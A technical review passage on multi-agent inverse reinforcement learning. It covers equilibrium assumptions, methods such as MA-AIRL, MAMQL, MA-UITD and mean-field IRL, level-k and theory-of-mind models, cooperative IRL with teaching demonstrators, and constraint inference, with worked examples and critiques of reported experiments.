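In a small game, the observer can count how often each agent chooses each action in each state. This doesn't work when agents move through continuous space, because they almost never visit the same state twice. The observer can instead look for rewards that make the recorded joint actions as probable as possible, but must then compute those probabilities. A quantal response equilibrium gives them only as the solution to a set of simultaneous equations. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) avoids this problem by defining an equilibrium through a procedure in which agents take turns.

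### Taking turns to respond

They call it the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-shot game, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start from any joint action.
2. Hold everyone else's current action fixed and redraw the first agent's action by the Boltzmann rule, so that better replies are more likely.
3. Redraw the next agent's action in the same way, in response to the first agent's new action, and continue through the group.
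4. Repeat until the frequencies of the joint actions settle. These long-run frequencies are the predicted joint policy.

At the crossing with $\beta = 1$, a driver whose turn it is to choose goes with probability 73% if the other driver is currently stopping and 27% if the other is going. The table compares the long-run result with the quantal response equilibrium, where each driver responds to the other's average behaviour.

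| Outcome | Quantal response equilibrium | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 25% | 13% |
| Only driver 1 goes | 25% | 37% |
| Only driver 2 goes | 25% | 37% |
| Both go | 25% | 13% |

The drivers who take turns avoid each other fairly well without a traffic light, because each reacts to what the other is doing.

For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the last step, running the procedure in each state with Q-values in place of payoffs. Each agent's Q-values include a bonus for keeping its own later choices random.

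### Fitting one agent at a time

The long-run frequencies usually have no formula, so the observer still can't compute the probability of a recorded joint action directly. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability given what the others did:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}|s) \;\approx\; \prod_i \pi_i(a^i\,|\,\mathbf{a}^{-i},s).$$

This can be a poor approximation of the probability. The product gives a 7% probability that both drivers go, while the true probability is 13%. But each factor depends on only one agent's reward, so the observer can fit the agents separately. With enough data, the best-fitting rewards are still correct if the model is correct.

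When driver 2 stopped, driver 1 went 73% of the time, so the observer infers that going was better for driver 1 by 1. When driver 2 went, driver 1 went 27% of the time, so going was worse by 1. An observer who assumed a quantal response equilibrium could learn only the average of these two effects from one opponent. The extra information comes from the correlation between the drivers' actions.

Long games add another difficulty, because normalising the probabilities means summing over every possible trajectory. The algorithm MA-AIRL estimates that sum by training a policy $q_i$ for each agent to imitate the demonstrator. It alternates between two steps:

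- **Rewards:** a discriminator for each agent estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. It has the form $D_i = e^{f_i}/(e^{f_i}+q_i)$, and training adjusts $f_i$ to tell the two apart.
- **Policies:** each policy learns to maximise $\log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$, which equals $f_i - \log q_i$. This is a reward of $f_i$ plus the usual bonus for randomness.

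To exclude shaping from the result, Yu and colleagues write $f_i$ as a reward estimate plus a shaping term, and keep only the reward estimate.

They compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates several agents without modelling their rewards. The demonstrators were simulated agents trained on the true rewards, and each method received 200 episodes of 50 steps. The table gives the rank correlation, as Bergerson reproduces it, between inferred and true rewards across trajectories. A value of 1 means that both rewards order the trajectories identically.

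| Task | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation: three agents cover three landmarks | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication: a speaker guides a listener to a landmark | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away: an adversary blocks an agent's way to a target | 0.538 | 0.721 |

These were strong results in 2019, but MA-GAIL was easy to beat at recovering rewards. Its discriminator drifts towards an output of one half for every input as the imitation improves, and its correlation in the navigation task did fall during training. The keep-away average also masks a large difference between the two players, since MA-AIRL's correlation was 0.907 for the adversary and only 0.534 for the agent with the target.

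### When no joint distribution fits

The turn-taking procedure gives each agent a rule for responding to the others. If all agents share one reward, some joint distribution is consistent with all of these rules. The same is true at the crossing, where the drivers' rewards differ but are compatible. If agents want opposite things, such a distribution may not exist.

Suppose a pursuer and an evader each choose left or right. The pursuer gets 1 if they match and the evader gets 1 if they don't. With $\beta = 1$, they match 73% of the time under the pursuer's rule, whichever side the evader is on, but 27% of the time under the evader's rule. No joint distribution can satisfy both rules. The procedure still converges, but they match 27% of the time if the evader moves last and 73% if the pursuer does.

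The error carries over to the inferred rewards. If the evader always moves last, the two match in 27% of the records. An observer who fits the pursuer's choices to the evader's will conclude that the pursuer's reward is exactly 1 higher for not matching than for matching. More data would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' rules can be incompatible. They cite results showing that the procedure works well when the rules are learned from a large data set, because such rules are nearly consistent with each other. These results offer little reassurance here, because the incompatibility comes from the pursuer and the evader having conflicting goals rather than from estimation error. The proof that the pseudolikelihood finds the right rewards also requires the long-run frequencies to agree with every agent's rule.

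*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the rules are compatible, agents who act at the same moment can't respond to each other's current actions. If the drivers at the crossing choose simultaneously and each goes half the time, driver 1's choice is unrelated to driver 2's. The pseudolikelihood then estimates both of driver 1's effects as zero, although their true values are 1 and −1.

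MA-AIRL is less exposed to these problems than the theory behind it, because its policies depend only on the state, not on other agents' current actions. That may be why it did reasonably well in keep-away. But the demonstrators were trained with an ordinary algorithm, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether agents behave as the equilibrium predicts. Turn-taking is more plausible for people who watch each other as they move. Bergerson describes an application by Alsaleh and Sayed (2021) to cyclists and pedestrians in three shared spaces in Vancouver and New York. Alsaleh and Sayed warned that local norms may not carry over to other places.

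### Averaging over the other agents

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, return to agents who respond to each other's average behaviour. Their method, MAMQL, learns for each agent the value of its own action averaged over the others' policies,

$$\bar Q_i(s,a^i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}^{-i}} \pi^{-i}(\mathbf{a}^{-i}|s)\,Q_i(s,a^i,\mathbf{a}^{-i}),$$

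and assumes that the agent applies the Boltzmann rule to these values. This is the quantal response condition. With the others averaged out, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and MAMQL solves it with an existing method, IQ-Learn, that fits Q-values directly to demonstrations. There is no discriminator to train.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1 each, or purple gems together for a reward of 6. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup. In the third task, four cars negotiate a crossing. The table gives average returns.

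| | Gems | Overcooked | Four-car crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn extended to joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL also needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. The squared error of its inferred rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than that of the alternatives.

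Behaviour with one set of opponents still determines each agent's reward only on average over the others' actions, so MAMQL fills in the rest with a neural network. Haynam and colleagues note that all their demonstrators were simulated, and that people have biases the Boltzmann rule cannot capture.

MAMQL's lead over MA-AIRL depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues ran both on a cooperative task in which two agents cover two landmarks. MA-AIRL came closer to the demonstrators' return of −21.6, reaching −22.1 compared with MAMQL's −28.1. In a version of Gems, MAMQL was again well ahead, with 2.59 to MA-AIRL's 0.52.

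Zhang and colleagues' method, MA-UITD, beat both in each task, with −21.8 and 2.95. It also averages over the other agents, but it learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas MAMQL and MA-AIRL must try out their policies during training. It handles continuous actions too. For each action, it estimates how much of each reward feature will follow, given how the others behaved in the recordings, then finds feature weights that make the demonstrated actions attractive. It assumes each agent's expectations about the others are correct. Zhang and colleagues say the result is one reward compatible with the behaviour and not necessarily the true one. With continuous actions, rank correlations with the true reward were only 0.29 to 0.40, though these compare single steps, which is a harder test than Yu and colleagues' comparison of whole trajectories.

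They also applied MA-UITD to five pairs of mice that were rewarded only when both were in the same zone. The inferred rewards suggested that leaders cared mostly about where they were, while followers cared about staying close to the leader, which fits how the mice behaved. But the model adds separate terms for position and distance, so it cannot represent the same-zone rule. The followers' apparent preference for staying close may partly be a substitute for that rule.

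An observer who can choose the groups can also learn about rewards by watching each agent in more than one group. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus an altruism level times the others' average intrinsic reward. They prove that if each agent appears in two groups that differ enough, the intrinsic rewards are determined up to a constant. In the best case, this takes one extra agent and three groups. They describe quantal response equilibria as unique, which is false in the stag hunt example, but their argument starts from the observed policies and probably doesn't need uniqueness.

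### Treating a population as a distribution

Averaging over the others gets harder as their number grows. With thousands of agents, it is easier to ignore who is doing what and record only the share of the population in each state. A mean-field game is a model in which each agent's reward and transitions depend on its own state and action and on this distribution, $\mu$. A mean-field Nash equilibrium is a policy $\pi$ and a sequence of distributions that satisfy two conditions. The policy must be a best response to the distributions, and the distributions must be the ones that arise when everyone follows the policy:

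$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s) \sum_a \pi_t(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a,\mu_t).$$

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) notes that such a policy is also close to a Nash equilibrium when the population is large but finite.

A game can have several of these equilibria. Suppose people choose between two messaging apps, and the reward for using one is the share of the population that uses it. In equilibrium, everyone uses the first app, everyone uses the second, or the population splits evenly, which leaves each person indifferent.

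*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds an entropy bonus to each agent's reward. The bonus lets agents make mistakes and gives each agent exactly one best policy for any given distribution, but there can still be more than one equilibrium. In the apps example, only the even split is an equilibrium at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 4$ the first app can have 2%, 50% or 98% of users. Bergerson, who reviewed an earlier version by Chen, Liu and Khoussainov, credits the entropy bonus with making the equilibrium unique, which is true only when the noise is large enough relative to the rewards. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, which only fixes the unit of reward, and assume that the demonstrated equilibrium is unique.

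Inferring the reward looks circular because each candidate reward implies a different policy and therefore a different population, which changes the reward again. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating the population distribution from the demonstrations and holding it fixed. This reduces the task to a single-agent problem, which their algorithm, MF-AIRL, solves much as MA-AIRL does.

As with the stag hunters, the observer can then infer the reward without knowing about the other equilibria. If 98% of people use the first app, the log-odds are about 3.8 and the difference in shares is 0.96, so $\beta$ times the value of a full share is 4, which is correct. The observer would learn nothing from an even split, because the apps would then be equally attractive however much people cared about company.

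An earlier method by Yang and colleagues (2018) treats the whole population as one agent that maximises average reward. Given the even split, where everyone gets 0.5 although they could all get 1 by choosing the same app, it would have to conclude, wrongly, that people like being divided. Bergerson describes mean-field Nash equilibria in general as restricted to socially optimal behaviour, but this restriction applies only to Yang and colleagues' reduction.

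### What the mean-field experiments tested

Chen and colleagues tested MF-AIRL on five simulated tasks, including product investment, the spread of malware and a population version of rock-paper-scissors. When the demonstrators followed the entropy-regularised equilibrium, MF-AIRL came closest to their behaviour in every task. It was still the closest when the environment changed after training, though sometimes only by a small margin. In the most revealing test, they reduced the noise. The table gives the difference between the learned and demonstrated policies, where 0 means identical, for MF-AIRL and for an earlier method that assumes a mean-field Nash equilibrium.

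| Task | No noise: MF-AIRL | No noise: Nash method | Slight noise ($\beta = 10$): MF-AIRL | Slight noise: Nash method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Malware | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Virus infection | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 9.71 | 9.36 | 7.09 | 8.40 |
| Left or right | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Each method did better on the behaviour it assumes. The Nash method's advantage without noise was small, so an observer who is unsure loses little by allowing for noise. But the noise was always of the kind that MF-AIRL assumes, and none of the simulated populations had a systematic bias.

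Later work has mostly added guarantees. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) study populations whose distribution no longer changes. They use maximum entropy inference and require the policy to keep the distribution unchanged. If the reward is linear in the features, this is a convex problem, so gradient descent reaches the best solution. They assume that the observer knows the distribution exactly, and in their two simulated examples they check the recovered policies but not the rewards. A stable population also shows how people act at only one distribution, so predicting how users would behave if malware were rarer relies on the assumed form of the reward.

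*Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) describes its inverse method as the first for cooperative populations, but this overlooks the reduction by Yang and colleagues, which suits exactly this case.

### When agents are not interchangeable

Mean-field methods usually assume that everyone has the same reward. Suppose instead that half of the population values the first app at 2 more than the second, the other half has the opposite preference, and nobody cares what others use. With $\beta = 1$, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the first app, so its overall share is 50%. An observer who assumes a shared reward would infer that everyone is indifferent and predict that a discount worth 1 would raise the app's share to 73%. The actual share would be 61%, because most people strongly prefer one app.

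If the observer can see which group a person belongs to, Chen and colleagues suggest including the group in the person's state. Otherwise, the observer has to infer it. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a hidden variable that represents the objective behind each demonstration.

The approximation also assumes that no individual can affect the distribution, which fails in small groups and when a few agents have unusual influence. But population size alone doesn't reliably predict whether the approximation will work. Bergerson describes simulations by Bosse and colleagues that compared models of individuals with models of whole populations. For investment decisions, the population model was a good substitute in large populations but not in small ones, while for an epidemic the result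 was the opposite.

### Replacing selfish demonstrations with cooperative ones

Fukumoto, Tadokoro and Takadama (2020) developed the archive method from Bergerson's review, which gradually replaces the original demonstrations with ones in which the agents don't interfere with each other. Each original demonstrator solves a maze as if alone. Each agent uses maximum entropy to infer a reward from its own demonstrator, practises with that reward, and infers it again when the demonstrations change. The agents found cooperative behaviour in far fewer steps than with maximum entropy inference alone.

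This is a training algorithm, not an equilibrium, because it never checks whether an agent could gain by deviating. Suppose two robots need the same corridor and one waits in a corner for the other to pass. Neither interferes with the other, so the archive can store the pair, even if the waiting robot would have done better by taking another route. Bergerson adds that the method needs a long period of observation and becomes more demanding as the cooperative behaviour moves further from the original demonstrations.

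## Modelling how agents reason about each other and about the observer

In a Nash or quantal response equilibrium, each agent correctly anticipates how the others behave. Two drivers who meet for the first time haven't had a chance to learn how the other behaves, so each has to guess. An observer can model these guesses either by assuming how many steps each driver thinks ahead or by inferring what each believes the other wants. Both approaches allow the guesses to be wrong, so they don't require the drivers to be in equilibrium.

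### Levels of reasoning

A level-k model starts with a level-0 agent, who ignores how others might respond. A level-1 agent chooses its actions expecting everyone else to be at level 0, a level-2 agent expects everyone else to be at level 1, and so on. The observer also has to assume how a level-0 agent behaves. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) uses a level-0 driver who maximises immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects.

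At the crossing from the earlier sections, a driver gets 5 if they go and the other stops, 4 if both stop, 1 if they stop and the other goes, and 0 if both go. Without noise, the levels work out as follows.

| Driver 1's level | Expects driver 2 to | Best action | What the observer infers if driver 1 goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay still | Go | Going alone is better than both stopping (true) |
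| 1 | Go | Stop | A collision is better than giving way (false) |
| 2 | Stop | Go | Going alone is better than both stopping (true) |

An observer who wrongly assumes level 1 therefore mistakes an ordinary driver for one who would rather crash than wait.

Tian and colleagues use the quantal version, in which each level follows the Boltzmann rule and expects noisy behaviour from the level below. With $\beta = 1$, a level-0 driver goes 73% of the time, a level-1 driver 39% and a level-2 driver 56%. A driver who goes 73% of the time could be at level 0, or could be at level 1 and value a collision at 2 instead of 0, which makes going better by 1 whatever the other driver does. Both explanations fit the 73% rate perfectly, so observing more meetings at the same crossing would not show which is correct.

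### Inferring levels and rewards together

Tian and colleagues infer both from whole interactions, in which the levels may predict different behaviour at different moments. Given a current guess at everyone's rewards, their algorithm computes the policy $\pi^{k}$ of each level $k$. It starts with all levels equally probable and updates after each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$P(k\,|\,\text{actions up to } t) \;\propto\; \pi^{k}(a_t|s_t)\;P(k\,|\,\text{actions up to } t-1).$$

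If a driver at the crossing goes once, the probabilities of levels 0, 1 and 2 change from a third each to 44%, 23% and 33%. The algorithm then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded actions more probable on average, weighting each level by its probability, and repeats both steps until the rewards settle.

The method recovered rewards well for simulated agents in a Pac-Man game and a driving game, but those agents followed the same level-k model that the method assumes. The more informative test used recordings of real drivers forced to merge into an occupied lane, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. Tian and colleagues compared their method with one that assumes every driver reasons at level 1 and one that fixes in advance who leads and who follows.

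| | Inferred levels | Everyone at level 1 | Fixed leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the real trajectories | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |
| Correct predictions of who yields | 93% | 73% | 60% |

In one test interaction, the level-1 model produced a deadlock in which both drivers yielded because each expected the other to push ahead. The inferred rewards look plausible. The merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver already in the lane cared less about safety, perhaps because they left it to the merging driver, who did not have right of way.

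These results suggest that allowing different levels works better than fixing them, though they cover only 15 interactions. They don't show that level-k reasoning describes drivers better than an equilibrium does, because neither alternative was an equilibrium method. Bergerson adds that Tian and colleagues demonstrated the method with only two players, although they say it extends to more.

The update also assumes a driver's level stays constant throughout an interaction. In the traffic data, Tian and colleagues noticed what looked like a short contest at the start, in which both drivers moved to higher levels to gain an advantage. Suppose a driver reasons at level 0 at one crossing and goes, then reasons at level 1 at the next and stops. After both actions, the update gives levels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 29%, 35% and 36%, so level 2 is the most likely even though the driver never used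 it. The reward estimate relies on these probabilities, so this error can affect it too.

### Guessing what a teammate wants

Agents may also be unsure about each other's goals. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) propose a method, MIRL-ToM, that gives the observer a list of possible reward functions, or profiles, for each agent. The observer first works out what each agent would have believed about its teammate at every step, assuming that agents learn about each other through the same kind of Bayesian update. It then applies maximum entropy inference to one agent at a time, simulating the teammate according to those beliefs.

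They tested it on a simulated rescue in which a medic and an explorer must both be present to evacuate a victim. The demonstrations were 16 trajectories of 25 steps. When the observer assumed that each agent was certain its teammate's goals were the opposite of what they really were, the inferred rewards never converged. A medic who believed this would have little reason to call the explorer and wait, so no reward explained the behaviour well. An observer can at least detect this failure, whereas the many wrong models in earlier sections fit the data perfectly. When the opposite goals were just one of three profiles, the update soon ruled them out.

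The table compares the medic's inferred reward weights with the true ones.

| Medic's reward for | True weight | Teammate's true reward known | True reward on the list | True reward not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The medic's true reward for evacuating was 21 times the reward for waiting, but the inferred weights were about equal. This also happened when the observer knew exactly what the medic believed, so errors about beliefs were not the main cause. Waiting usually came before an evacuation, so the demonstrations may not have shown which of the two the medic valued. The inferred rewards still reproduced the behaviour fairly well, with 2.6 to 2.8 evacuations per trajectory compared with 2.9 in the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues also tested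 demonstrators who started out uncertain about each other, and the method again reproduced their behaviour.

### Treating beliefs as an input

MA-UITD, the October 2026 method from the previous section, assigns agent $i$'s action the value $\bar\psi_i(s,a^i)^\top w_i$, where $\bar\psi_i$ is the expected discounted sum of the reward features and $w_i$ contains the agent's weights on them. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the agent's belief about the others affects only $\bar\psi_i$, so changing the belief does not change the form of the reward. The model is a quantal response equilibrium if each agent's belief matches the others' actual policies, and a level-k model if the agent expects the others to reason one level below it.

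The method imposes no equilibrium in principle, but Zhang and colleagues take each agent's beliefs from the recordings, which reintroduces the quantal response condition.

The choice matters when agents misjudge each other. Suppose two level-1 drivers meet at the crossing. Each expects the other to go 73% of the time, but each actually goes only 39% of the time. An observer who knows every payoff except the one for a collision, and assumes the drivers' beliefs are accurate, would infer that a collision is worth −1.8, when it is worth 0. The drivers were cautious because each overestimated how often the other would go, but the observer attributes their caution to a greater fear of crashing.

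Zhang and colleagues tested the method on between 500 and 4,000 recorded episodes per task. These are the correlations between inferred and true rewards when agents chose from a fixed list of actions:

| Task | MA-AIRL | MAMQL | MA-UITD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents cover two landmarks | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| Adversary blocks an agent's way to a target: adversary | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Adversary blocks an agent's way to a target: other agent | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
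| Gems | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

MAMQL earned good returns in Gems even though its learned reward barely correlated with the true one, so successful imitation was poor evidence that it had learned the right reward. MA-UITD did less well with continuous actions. Its correlation for the blocking adversary fell to 0.34, and the learned adversary's return was −2.29, compared with −0.06 for the demonstrator.

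Half of the Gems data came from fully cooperative play and half from fully competitive play. A cooperative player presumably expected a cooperative partner, but averaging over all the recordings gives a partner who cooperates half the time. The assumed belief may therefore be wrong for every player early in an episode, before the players' positions reveal which kind of game it is.

The follower mice may similarly only appear to prefer closeness. A follower might stay close because it expects the leader to choose the right zone, not because it likes company. Zhang and colleagues do not infer beliefs and rewards together or handle larger groups, and leave both to future work. They also warn that the rewards inferred for situations outside the recordings depend mostly on the settings of the neural network.

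### When the demonstrator knows who is watching

People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to change what they do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a Markov game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. Both gain when the robot learns $\theta$, so the person has a reason to teach it.

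In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 46.92 |
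| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51 |

Two staples would be the best choice for someone working alone, but the robot would then conclude that the person wants staples and make only staples. By choosing one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 at the start but gains about 4 overall. For the same reason, one of each is the best choice whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

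An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal and working alone would infer from one of each that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, which rules out the true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that even when the robot's inference is the best response to such a demonstrator, the person can do better by violating the robot's assumption.

They also simulated a navigation task in which the robot used maximum entropy inference. An ordinary expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstrator also visited other valuable places. Over 500 random rewards, the teaching demonstrations improved both the inferred rewards and the robot's behaviour. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise, because many different rewards predict the same path if the robot expects near-perfect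 behaviour.

The best joint strategy is hard to compute, and it assumes that the person and the robot can agree on it in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people cannot be programmed to follow such a strategy. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and allowed for people who are not fully rational. This made larger problems solvable, and in those problems the simulated person taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

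### Which misreading costs more

An observer therefore has to decide whether to read a demonstration as teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who just pursues the goal, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person, who is trying to teach, always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. It lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If the person was not trying to teach, the second conclusion is much too strong.

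Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any task in which the person and the observer share a payoff $U$. Write $H$ for the person, $R$ for the observer, and the subscripts $L$ and $P$ for literal and pedagogic:

$$U(H_P,R_P) \;\ge\; U(H_P,R_L) \;\ge\; U(H_L,R_L) \;\ge\; U(H_L,R_P).$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic observer is the best response to a pedagogic person, and the last holds because the literal observer is the best response to a literal one. The middle one holds because teaching a literal observer is, by assumption, at least as good as not teaching. Reading a teacher literally therefore gives a better result than reading a literal person as a teacher.

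The ranking does not quite determine which observer to build, because a designer can choose the observer but not the person. Suppose the literal observer's payoff is 70 when the person is teaching and 60 when they are not, while the pedagogic observer's payoffs are 100 and 55. The literal observer has the better worst case by 5, but its payoff is 30 lower when the person is teaching. If most people teach, the pedagogic observer is the better choice.

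Data from people support the literal observer more strongly than the theorem does. Sixty participants moved through grids with three colours of tile, and each colour could be safe or lose them points. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. The literal observer identified the right reward at least as often as the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

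One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic observer's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal observer's hardly changed. But the pedagogic observer was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. The participants also believed they were teaching another person, and they might teach a robot differently.

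Giving the pedagogic observer a model that predicted people's moves better did not improve its inference. Milli and Dragan point out that better prediction can make inference worse. For example, a model's error about which of two revealing moves a teacher prefers does no harm if both moves indicate the same reward. Their numerical example is less persuasive, because it works only by pairing an accurate model of behaviour with a wrong prior over rewards.

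### An observer who takes part

A robot that shares an environment with a person can learn about the person's goal by changing the situation the person responds to. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a learner that commits to a policy at the start of each episode, before the person responds. In the paper's maze, the learner chooses which doors to unlock, and the person walks to a target that the learner doesn't know.

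Each choice of doors creates a new single-agent problem with the same reward, and a reward remains feasible only if it explains the person's behaviour in all of them. This provides the second environment that Cao and colleagues needed, and the learner can now design it. If a person with three open doors always takes the left one, locking that door shows which of the others they prefer. Locking it also makes the person worse off for that episode, so the learner has to balance learning the reward against helping the person. Kleine Büning and colleagues consider both optimal and Boltzmann-rational partners. In their experiments, learners that probed this way estimated the reward much better than passive observers.

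In that work, the learner and the person share a reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) allows the two agents' rewards to differ in any way, as when a car and a pedestrian want to reach different places without colliding. Its algorithm, BISIRL, has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner plays against the other agent, called the expert, and adjusts an estimate of the expert's reward until it explains the expert's actions. In the outer loop, the learner adjusts its policy to earn more of its own reward. To predict how two agents with given rewards would behave, BISIRL trains them together in simulation, so it again relies on an assumption about joint behaviour.

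Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the learner's objective shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. This shows that the algorithm settles down, but not that it finds the expert's true reward. They tested the algorithm on four simulated tasks, including one in which a robot and a person cross paths on the way to their goals.

| Return when crossing paths | Robot | Person |
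|---|---|---|
| Trained with both true rewards | −20.2 | −13.0 |
| BISIRL | −21.1 | −13.2 |
| Assumes that both share one reward | −54.2 | −38.1 |
| Learns from fixed demonstrations | −101.5 | −41.4 |

In all four tasks, BISIRL performed within 5% of training with the true rewards. The method that assumes a shared reward matched it only in a fully cooperative video game, which is good evidence against assuming cooperation when agents' goals differ.

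However, these returns come from pairing the learner's policy with the policy it had inferred for the expert, not with the real expert. In a deception game against an adversary, the learner scored 13.1 when it learned from fixed demonstrations, compared with 5.0 when it trained with the true rewards. The higher score may arise because the inferred adversary plays badly, and the learner could lose that advantage against a real one.

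## Inferring constraints from imperfect or interacting demonstrators

A demonstrator may avoid a high-reward action because it is forbidden or impossible. It is often more useful to model such a constraint separately from the reward than to treat it as a very low reward. For example, drivers with different destinations have different rewards but obey the same one-way signs. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers these constraints from behaviour.

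To infer constraints, the observer usually has to know the reward in advance. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Once the reward is fixed, the observer can infer constraints from the options the demonstrator passed up. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) give the example of a demonstrator who takes the longer of two bridges because there is a lion on the shorter one. An observer who doesn't know about the lion can still infer from the detour that agents should avoid the shorter bridge.

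This demonstrator has a suboptimality gap under the known reward. Earlier sections attributed such gaps to noise, bias or false beliefs, but constraint inference assumes that the demonstrator was following a rule. The observer therefore needs some reason to think that the demonstrator didn't just make a mistake.

### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add constraints to the maximum entropy model of whole paths. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, a path $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

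$$P(\xi\,|\,C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))\,\mathbf{1}[\xi \text{ obeys } C]}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities of the permitted paths sum to one. Forbidding a path makes all the others more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most behaviour the observer would otherwise have expected, without ruling out any demonstration. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds such constraints one at a time. They can apply to a place, an action or a feature, such as driving above a certain speed.

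Suppose a commuter can take either of two equally good roads to work, left or right, and the observer sees the commuter go left ten times out of ten. Without a constraint, the probability of this is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. If the right road is forbidden, the probability is 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of the constraint. This ratio depends heavily on the reward the observer assumes. The table gives the ratio for $\beta = 1$.

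| Value of the right road compared with the left | Odds in favour of "right is forbidden" |
|---|---|
| 3 lower | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 lower | 23 to 1 |
| Equal | 1,024 to 1 |
| 2 higher | 1.7 billion to 1 |

An observer who doesn't know that the commuter slightly prefers the left road will therefore be far too confident that there is a rule.

Habit could also explain the ten left turns. A commuter who always goes left out of habit would make them with probability 1, so the data can't favour a rule over this habit. The odds of 1,024 to 1 also assume that the commuter made a new choice every morning. If the commuter chose a road at random on the first day and then stuck to it, the probability of ten left turns is one half, and the odds in favour of a rule are only 2 to 1, even after another month of watching.

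A change in behaviour is better evidence of a constraint. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect a new obstacle. If the commuter had used both roads until last week, habit would be a much less likely explanation for ten left turns.

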